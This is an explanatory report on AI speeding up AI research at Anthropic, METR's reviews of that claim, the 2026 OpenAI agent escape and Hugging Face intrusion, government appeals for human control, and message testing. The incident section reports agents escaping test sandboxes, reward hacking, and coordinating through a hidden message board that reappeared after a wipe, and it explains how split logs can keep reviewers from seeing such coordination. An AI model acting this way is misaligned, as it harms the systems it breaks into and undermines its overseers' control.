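Researchers have to estimate *c* and *r*, which may both change over time, from a few years of data in which computing power and staff were also growing fast. In METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, Parker Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a model of whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.

### "When AI builds itself"

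In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). The warning that reached a wide audience was *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Clark, which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published on 4 June 2026.

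Much of Favaro and Clark's evidence was internal data that Anthropic had not published before. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark warn that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code still implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers achieve.

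Claude had also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speedups depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

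In a more open-ended project, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

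The evidence on research judgement is weaker. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases, where the human's next move had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

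One objection is that people still choose what to work on, and that this choice matters most. Favaro and Clark answer that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. They add that researchers who hand over the rest of their work can direct far more of it. But Amdahl's law, from computer science, limits the speedup. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic had already run into this limit with code review.

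Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, which they think unlikely, the trend stalls because judgement doesn't improve with scale, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which they think the evidence favours, the gains compound but people still set the direction. In the third, AI systems build their own successors and the pace depends almost entirely on computing power.

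This last future is the only one for which Favaro and Clark warn that full RSI "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". They start from self-improvement and ask where it leads, whereas the EU code of practice lists it as one of many causes of loss of control.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but the essay calls only for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development. Anthropic expects it would use this option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For that to happen, several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. One company could pause immediately,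 but that would mostly change which company leads.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its warning that its product may soon build its own successor also advertised the product. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the essay along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Claude judged some of them. Favaro and Clark include caveats, which count in their favour, but outsiders could not check the data.

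The warnings grew stronger in September. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work on its successors. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that several industry leaders joined a call for a slower pace that month. In October Anthropic promised that by 15 January 2027 it would have a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

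### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In May, an outside review by METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much about the level of risk. People are also poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their own work.

Anthropic's public risk report of August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version read by METR's evaluators was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated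 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's own measurement followed on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

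The published case rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, but METR could not tell which.

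The unreleased models made a large difference to the apparent pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably conclude that there had been a single jump in 2026 and no lasting change of pace. If he is right, the public can't reliably tell from released products when AI research is speeding up.

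METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". The acceleration METR found was therefore AI-assisted, but it was not recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

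Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment and was free to state its main conclusions, so its judgement is worth more than a company's description of itself. But the published evidence is much stronger support for a speedup in Anthropic's AI R&D than for a doubling of its speed.

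Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would imply about the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. In Anthropic's own example, an 81-fold gain in a year with only three times the computing power requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
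2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work. Going three times as fast with the same computers then takes nine times the work, and going twice as fast takes four times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for the present is ten times.

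Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is consistent with the calculation. But the result depends heavily on the starting value. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is used instead of 2, the first two steps give only about three times the work.

Cotra also showed that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires *r* to stay above *c*, which a single year of faster progress can't establish. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, which makes the most directly relevant evidence the hardest to judge.

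On her reading, Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The company had recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November, five days after METR published, it filed an amendment saying that it had. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

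The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. The difference may still matter in practice. Anthropic must have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic says no released model has. Its promise to delay development applies sooner, when such a model is imminent, but only if Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else.

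### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Huamani and Ortutay explain that "led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The share of tasks done by AI doesn't measure how much faster the company progresses. If AI takes over a quarter of the tasks but people still do the slowest ones, the next model may arrive no sooner. The trend is also hard to project. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures to project that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first ones,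 and Anthropic's tests of research judgement give some reason to doubt that.

Estimates of the overall speed-up differed too. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, while Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the figure at 1.5 or more in September. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with either estimate.

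## The agent incidents of 2026 and what governments said

Anthropic had warned about AI that might soon build its own successors. The incidents that alarmed governments in the summer of 2026 instead involved agents that got out of test environments and into computers they had no permission to use. UN officials and national leaders responded that autumn with a series of appeals, most of them about human control.

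### The OpenAI agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case started in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, where agents got past network restrictions between May and July. Developers run such tests in a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can practise attacks without reaching real computers. These agents reached the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

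The public learned about this in stages. Hugging Face had an attack before anyone outside knew who the attacker was, as the headline of SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reflects. OpenAI then disclosed in a blog post that its own technology was responsible. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported the disclosure on 22 July. In her account, a single agent running on several of OpenAI's most advanced models freed itself during a security test, got onto the internet and tried to hack Hugging Face. ("Rogue" is a disputed word for this.)

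Two reports published on 26 August describe many agents working together. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces how the board emerged, how it came back after a wipe, and how the attack on Hugging Face happened.

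Several agents working together can be harder for humans to oversee than one. If one agent finds a weakness, another tests it and a third uses it, a reviewer who reads each agent's log separately may find nothing alarming in any of them. To see the whole plan, the reviewer has to know that the agents are communicating, and where.

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR carried out METR's investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The investigation was brief, as its title indicates, but without it the public would have had to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

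OpenAI looked for causes both in the agents and in the setup around them. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, like a cleaning robot that covers its camera so it sees no dirt. Another was difficult tasks "without a safe exit". An agent that can't complete a task and has no accepted way to give up may look for an unauthorised route. OpenAI also examined how far its safeguards covered internal evaluations. The incident was therefore both a containment failure and a case of misalignment, and stronger network restrictions would have addressed only part of it.

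Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI* that the company called the incident a "warning shot" to the world. The incident was a loss of control in the looser sense, though far below the catastrophic end of the severity scales.

None of this required recursive self-improvement (RSI), since the agents did not need to redesign themselves or train a successor to escape. If OpenAI had stopped all automated AI research in the spring, the same models could have taken the same tests and escaped in the same way. AI assistance may have helped OpenAI build such capable models sooner, but equally capable models that people built without it would have posed the same problem.

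### Five appeals in twelve weeks

Between 7 September and 30 November, UN officials and national leaders made five prominent appeals about AI. None of them is binding.

| Appeal | Key wording | Does it name RSI? | Main requests | Who made or first signed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türk's speech and paper, September | "existential risk" | Apparently, in the paper | Red lines, independent verification, limits on RSI | The UN human rights chief |
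| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | "human direction, oversight and control" | No | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, a possible international institution | 22 leaders and ministers |
| Paris Call, 9 November | "loss of control" | Not in its list of risks | Common evaluation methods, published results, outside evaluation | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups |
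| Guterres's call, 23 November | "a common foundation for AI safety" | Not in its list of measures | A global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | The UN Secretary-General |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | "humans must always retain control" | Yes, in the speech proposing it | Four "guardrails" | Proposed by the British prime minister |

### Türk's speech and paper

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, spoke to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September. Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026) quotes him as sharing the concern of industry insiders that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity". He also said he would urge companies to reduce the risks. His phrase, like the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, describes the worst outcome but not how it might come about.

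The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Türk wanted international red lines, "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security, and independent verification instead of companies' reports on themselves. He also asked for assessments of AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, but no such agreement existed when Türk spoke.

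A paper from Türk on the governance of AI followed in mid-September. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, cites it in support of the much more direct demand that countries press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Mark Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for this demand, so his summary may be blunter than the original. If it is accurate, Türk asked for a limit on the process itself before it has caused any harm, which appears in none of the national leaders' texts that autumn. His office can only urge governments to impose such a limit.

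### The September call

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway led the next appeal, published on 21 September as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text. Its central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The leaders referred to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They named no company, but were evidently referring to the summer's incidents.

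The leaders did not define "direction", "oversight" or "control". On an ordinary reading, direction means people choose what a system works on, oversight means they can see and judge what it does, and control means they can change or stop it. OpenAI's staff chose the exercises for their agents, but for a while they had neither adequate oversight nor reliable control. The three together are therefore a higher standard than any one alone.

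The call does not mention RSI. The closest passage is a warning, attributed by the leaders to scientists and executives, that "the pace of development could outpace our ability to manage emerging risks". A government could sign this sentence without accepting that AI itself was speeding up development, because development can also speed up when companies spend more money, buy more chips or hire more people.

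The leaders made three sets of requests:

- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
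- **UN member states** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The leaders asked for testing, but OpenAI's agents escaped that summer during training and tests. A rule that requires more tests before deployment would therefore create more opportunities for escape, unless someone also sets standards for the test environments. Independent evaluators might notice a weak sandbox, but the leaders didn't specifically ask them to look for one.

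The request to UN member states could cover recursive self-improvement (RSI). An international institution might set a capability threshold for automated AI research, much as companies do in their own safety frameworks, and convene governments when a developer reaches it. The leaders did not specify any thresholds and promised only to explore the idea.

The call stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so any count of signatories needs a date. On 21 September the Finnish president's list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The signatories included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. News reports gave slightly different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. She also listed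 the most important absentees at that point: the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, and the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India.

### The American position

In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). In September he also brought together top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

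Trump objected to international governance, whatever the danger was called. Under President Biden, the United States had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which referred to "unintended issues of control". It did not sign a text with similar language in September 2026, and there is little reason to think it would have signed if the text had said "recursive self-improvement" instead. The choice of term may affect what a government does, but only if that government is already willing to act.

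American executives took a different position from their president. Aguirre reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Brussels Times reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead.

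### The Future of Life Institute's replies

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, thought the leaders had asked for too little. In his reply of 28 September, Brakel called the proposals for an international institution and on-site inspectors at AI companies "excellent first steps", but said "we need more". He wanted binding oversight, immediate limits on RSI, and no law shielding AI companies from liability.

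Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware verification, technology that lets outsiders check what AI chips are doing, and thought it could make a future agreement between China and the United States possible. Verification would help enforce limits on RSI, which are harder to check than whether a company tested a model before selling it. The sale is public, but automated research happens inside a data centre, where it may look like any other heavy use of computers.

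Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, had issued a longer list of demands four days earlier. He called for licences before companies develop or release a system, liability for companies and criminal liability for executives, and exclusion from the market for companies that break basic safety rules. He also called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". He cited the summer's incidents as his reason, writing that companies had "already lost control of their products".

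Aguirre used "loss of control" to describe the present and "RSI" to say what should stop. Halting RSI would not have kept OpenAI's agents in their sandbox, so linking the two requires an argument. One possible argument is that a company that can't contain today's agents shouldn't use them to build more capable ones faster. Someone who accepts this might still fix the sandboxes first. Of Aguirre's demands, licensing is the most directly relevant to what happened, since a regulator could refuse a licence to a developer with weak test environments.

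The institute returned to RSI on 18 November, after Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it might soon meet its own threshold for automated research. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories wanted to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The signatories included the writers Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, Aguirre, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark. Aguirre asked Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI at once and to press for laws that would make its competitors stop too.

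Their strongest evidence is the contrast between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. Amodei wrote in September that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", yet his company told prospective investors that Claude writes over 90% of its code. Aguirre asks for a law that would also cover Anthropic's competitors, which partly answers the company's continuing objection to stopping alone.

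Other parts of the institute's case are weaker. The institute wrote that "experts agree" the pursuit of RSI will rapidly create systems people can't control, but Bengio and colleagues had found experts divided over whether loss of control is plausible. The institute also defined RSI as "AI that can build itself", then cited METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing nearly twice as fast. But METR had measured research in which people still did essential work, which is RSI only in the loosest sense.

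### The Paris Call

France had stayed out of the September call, but on 9 November President Emmanuel Macron joined other leaders and AI companies in a new declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, including Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. They included both the company that ran the escaped agents and the company those agents had broken into. Yoshua Bengio signed for LawZero, his research organisation. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Google and Meta were not on the list. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

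The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to misuse (including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". As in the EU code of practice, loss of control is a result here, listed with its causes. "Growing autonomy" is broad enough to include AI systems that do research without people, but the signatories didn't mention them specifically.

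They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing tools and stress test results. Two companies may now test for the same behaviour in different ways, so readers can't tell whose model did better. A shared format would make results comparable, though the companies would still decide what counts as sensitive.

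Companies also promised to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, with independent evaluation by third parties. This goes further than the September call's request for tests before deployment, because it could cover the training and internal testing during which OpenAI's agents escaped. But the promise gives companies no standard to follow for sandboxes or automated research unless national authorities have set or recognized one.

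### Guterres in Bridgetown

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to the General Assembly in September. On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's news service.

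Reports differ on how much Guterres wanted done and by when. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says that he urged countries to develop the framework within a year. The Brussels Times reports that he asked them to establish it by next year. A government that only began discussions in 2027 could satisfy the UN's wording, but not the request as either news outlet reported it.

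The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't carry these out alone. Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. A near miss might be an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox but doesn't use it, and reporting it could let other developers learn from the case before anyone was harmed.

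Automated AI research is not on the list, although Guterres raised a related concern. Asked what people should take from the summit, he said that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Like Norbert Wiener in 1960, he was worried about machines outpacing the people responsible for them. He did not say what was making AI go faster, so his principle would apply equally to a company that automated its research and to one that hired more engineers.

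The word "control" had other meanings at these meetings. Addressing the Security Council the next day, Guterres warned against letting AI erode "human control over the use of force", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He meant people's authority over decisions to kill. A weapon that selects its own targets exactly as its commanders intended violates this principle, even though nobody has lost control of it in the sense AI developers mean.

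When asked, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should be a condition of the sale. Such a switch would protect a country that buys AI services from abroad. If an agent misbehaved in a Barbadian bank, officials could disconnect it without waiting for its developer. But they could not stop the same model from running elsewhere, so the company would keep control of the model itself.

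Xinhua reports that Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne thought the summit had heeded the call from Stubb and Støre, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concentrated on investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Many governments in those countries considered access to computing power and expertise at least as pressing as either of the dangers that worried richer governments.

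### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was the first of these leaders to discuss RSI and human control together. The United Kingdom had not signed the September call, but Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November he gave details to the Liaison Committee, a House of Commons committee that questions prime ministers.

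*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes the Prime Minister as warning of "systems that could build themselves without human control, known as Recursive Self Improvement". He said the world is approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards such systems. His proposed remedy was for nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

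Burnham joined the two ideas by defining RSI as something that happens without human control. Looser definitions also cover RSI that people control, but his leaves only the dangerous kind. This makes his warning easy to follow, but it also removes the question of whether a company can automate most of its research and still direct it, on which Anthropic and its critics disagree.

His office described the tipping point more carefully, as the point when AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand "or guarantee we could control". This makes loss of control a possible consequence of RSI, as in Anthropic's essay, and no longer part of the definition.

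The evidence behind the speech came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes the letter that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham on 29 November. They told him that nobody has a method for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes their view that current methods have "significant limitations".

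They cited company figures to show that AI was already building AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares, and Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development. These figures suggest that companies rely heavily on AI for research, but they do not show how close companies are to doing that research without people.

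The institute's own measurements in the letter were of hacking ability. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. Task length grows about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and more than 5-fold at the second. Such growth makes an escape like the one at OpenAI more dangerous, but the institute was not measuring self-improvement.

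Burnham also discussed an attack that had hit the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. If so, it was misuse, with people directing the AI. He had linked three dangers in one appearance, though an attack by criminals requires neither a loss of control nor RSI.

The Manchester Compact would rest on four guardrails:

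1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham cites RSI as a reason for urgency, but none of his guardrails is aimed at it. They would not cap the share of research that AI does, require a person to approve each new model, or slow development at a threshold. Suppose a company has AI systems design a successor while two managers sign off on work they no longer fully understand. The company could satisfy the guardrails on openness and checking by reporting this openly and inviting experts to inspect it. Whether it satisfied the guardrail on stepping in would depend on whether the managers could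 still tell that something was wrong.

That guardrail is also the hardest to meet. It combines alignment ("does what people want") with human oversight, and de Zoete and Burnikell had told Burnham the day before that nobody knows how to guarantee alignment. Read strictly, the guardrail would rule out every frontier model now in use, but a lenient reading would require only reasonable efforts, which most developers already say they make. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may settle which reading Britain intends.

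The compact was still a proposal in early December, and no other government had to take a position on it. The G20 includes both China and the United States, and the United States had rejected international governance of AI two months earlier. Burnham's principle that humans must retain control is broad enough for both countries to accept, but an agreed limit on RSI would require each to trust that the other's companies were obeying it.

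### The European Commission's planned investigations

Of these authorities, only the European Commission could act under existing law. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

The wording of the EU's rules makes such a case easier to bring. The code of practice treats loss of control as a risk in itself and self-improvement as one of its possible sources. Officials can therefore ask whether a company assessed and contained the risk that its agents would escape, without first showing that any model had improved itself. If the code had named recursive self-improvement as the risk and left out loss of control, it would not have covered the summer's incidents.

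The agents escaped during testing, and that may cause more difficulty than the term "loss of control". Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act, The Next Web reported in October. The code covers a model's development as well as its sale, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law it is meant to explain. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could regulate loss of control after a model reaches customers but would have little power over the tests in which it had occurred.

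## Tests of what lawmakers and voters respond to

Little research shows how audiences respond to "loss of control" or "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Most of the evidence comes from tests of messages about related dangers, polls that happened to use one of the phrases, and campaigners' accounts of their own meetings.

### Briefings for British lawmakers

Between late 2024 and May 2025, Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British lawmakers for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (leticiagarcia, 2025), covers roughly equal numbers of MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85% of these lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such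 as drafting a speech.

García Martínez found that lawmakers' reactions to a warning depended on who it came from. When she told them herself that AI could cause human extinction, they asked how, and she felt she lacked the authority to convince them. When she began by showing them the 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories, they became curious about what had worried the heads of AI companies. She introduced loss of control in a similar way, citing the 2025 international report and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

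Loss of control also needed some explanation first. Some lawmakers assumed that an AI system does only what engineers have programmed it to do. García Martínez answered that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that it learns from data and nobody writes its behaviour line by line. She explained this before describing experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. Lawmakers can accept that comparison without a theory of how AI might escape control.

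In the comments on García Martínez's account, one reader argued that persuading policymakers that AI has big risks matters less than explaining loss of control, a problem they hardly have to consider with other dangerous technologies. García Martínez agreed, saying that loss of control shows why laws should cover how companies develop AI as well as how people use it. But neither offered evidence that lawmakers who heard more about loss of control were more likely to act. She mentioned RSI in her replies only as one of several things ControlAI wanted a regulator to be able to prohibit.

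One in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign statement. The statement, which she quotes in full in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, mentions extinction and superintelligence and calls for binding regulation, but uses neither "loss of control" nor "recursive self-improvement". A public signature is better evidence of agreement than a polite response in a meeting, but it doesn't show which part of the briefing persuaded the lawmaker.

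The campaign also gives a reason to distrust predictions about wording. Early on, MPs and staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers had signed it by February 2026.

The success rate rose over time, although the statement stayed the same. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, counts 125 signatories by May 2026. Of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% did so after a meeting. García Martínez says that once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, they introduced colleagues, and others found it easier to join. She was also refining her explanation, so the figures can't separate the effect of better arguments from that of seeing respected colleagues sign.

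All these figures come from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and declares the conflict of interest. The article compares the campaign with eight others, on subjects such as climate change and Britain's membership of the EU, but not with one that describes the danger from AI differently. The lawmakers had also chosen to accept a meeting, and no comparison group heard a different message.

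American politicians have used both phrases. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?* that collects eight statements from the summer of 2025. Three of the speakers worried about people losing control of AI or being unable to control it, including one who feared "the race to be the first to lose control". One mentioned recursive self-improvement as a threshold after which AI might advance very fast. Campaigners picked the quotations, so the collection doesn't show how common either phrase is in Congress.

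### Tests of messages on voters

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) aimed to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

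This method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of people who picked it as best minus the share who picked it as worst. If 100 people see a message, and 40 pick it as the best of the four and 10 as the worst, it scores +30. The method stops people from giving every message a high mark, but the scores are only relative, so the winning message might still not persuade anyone to sign a petition.

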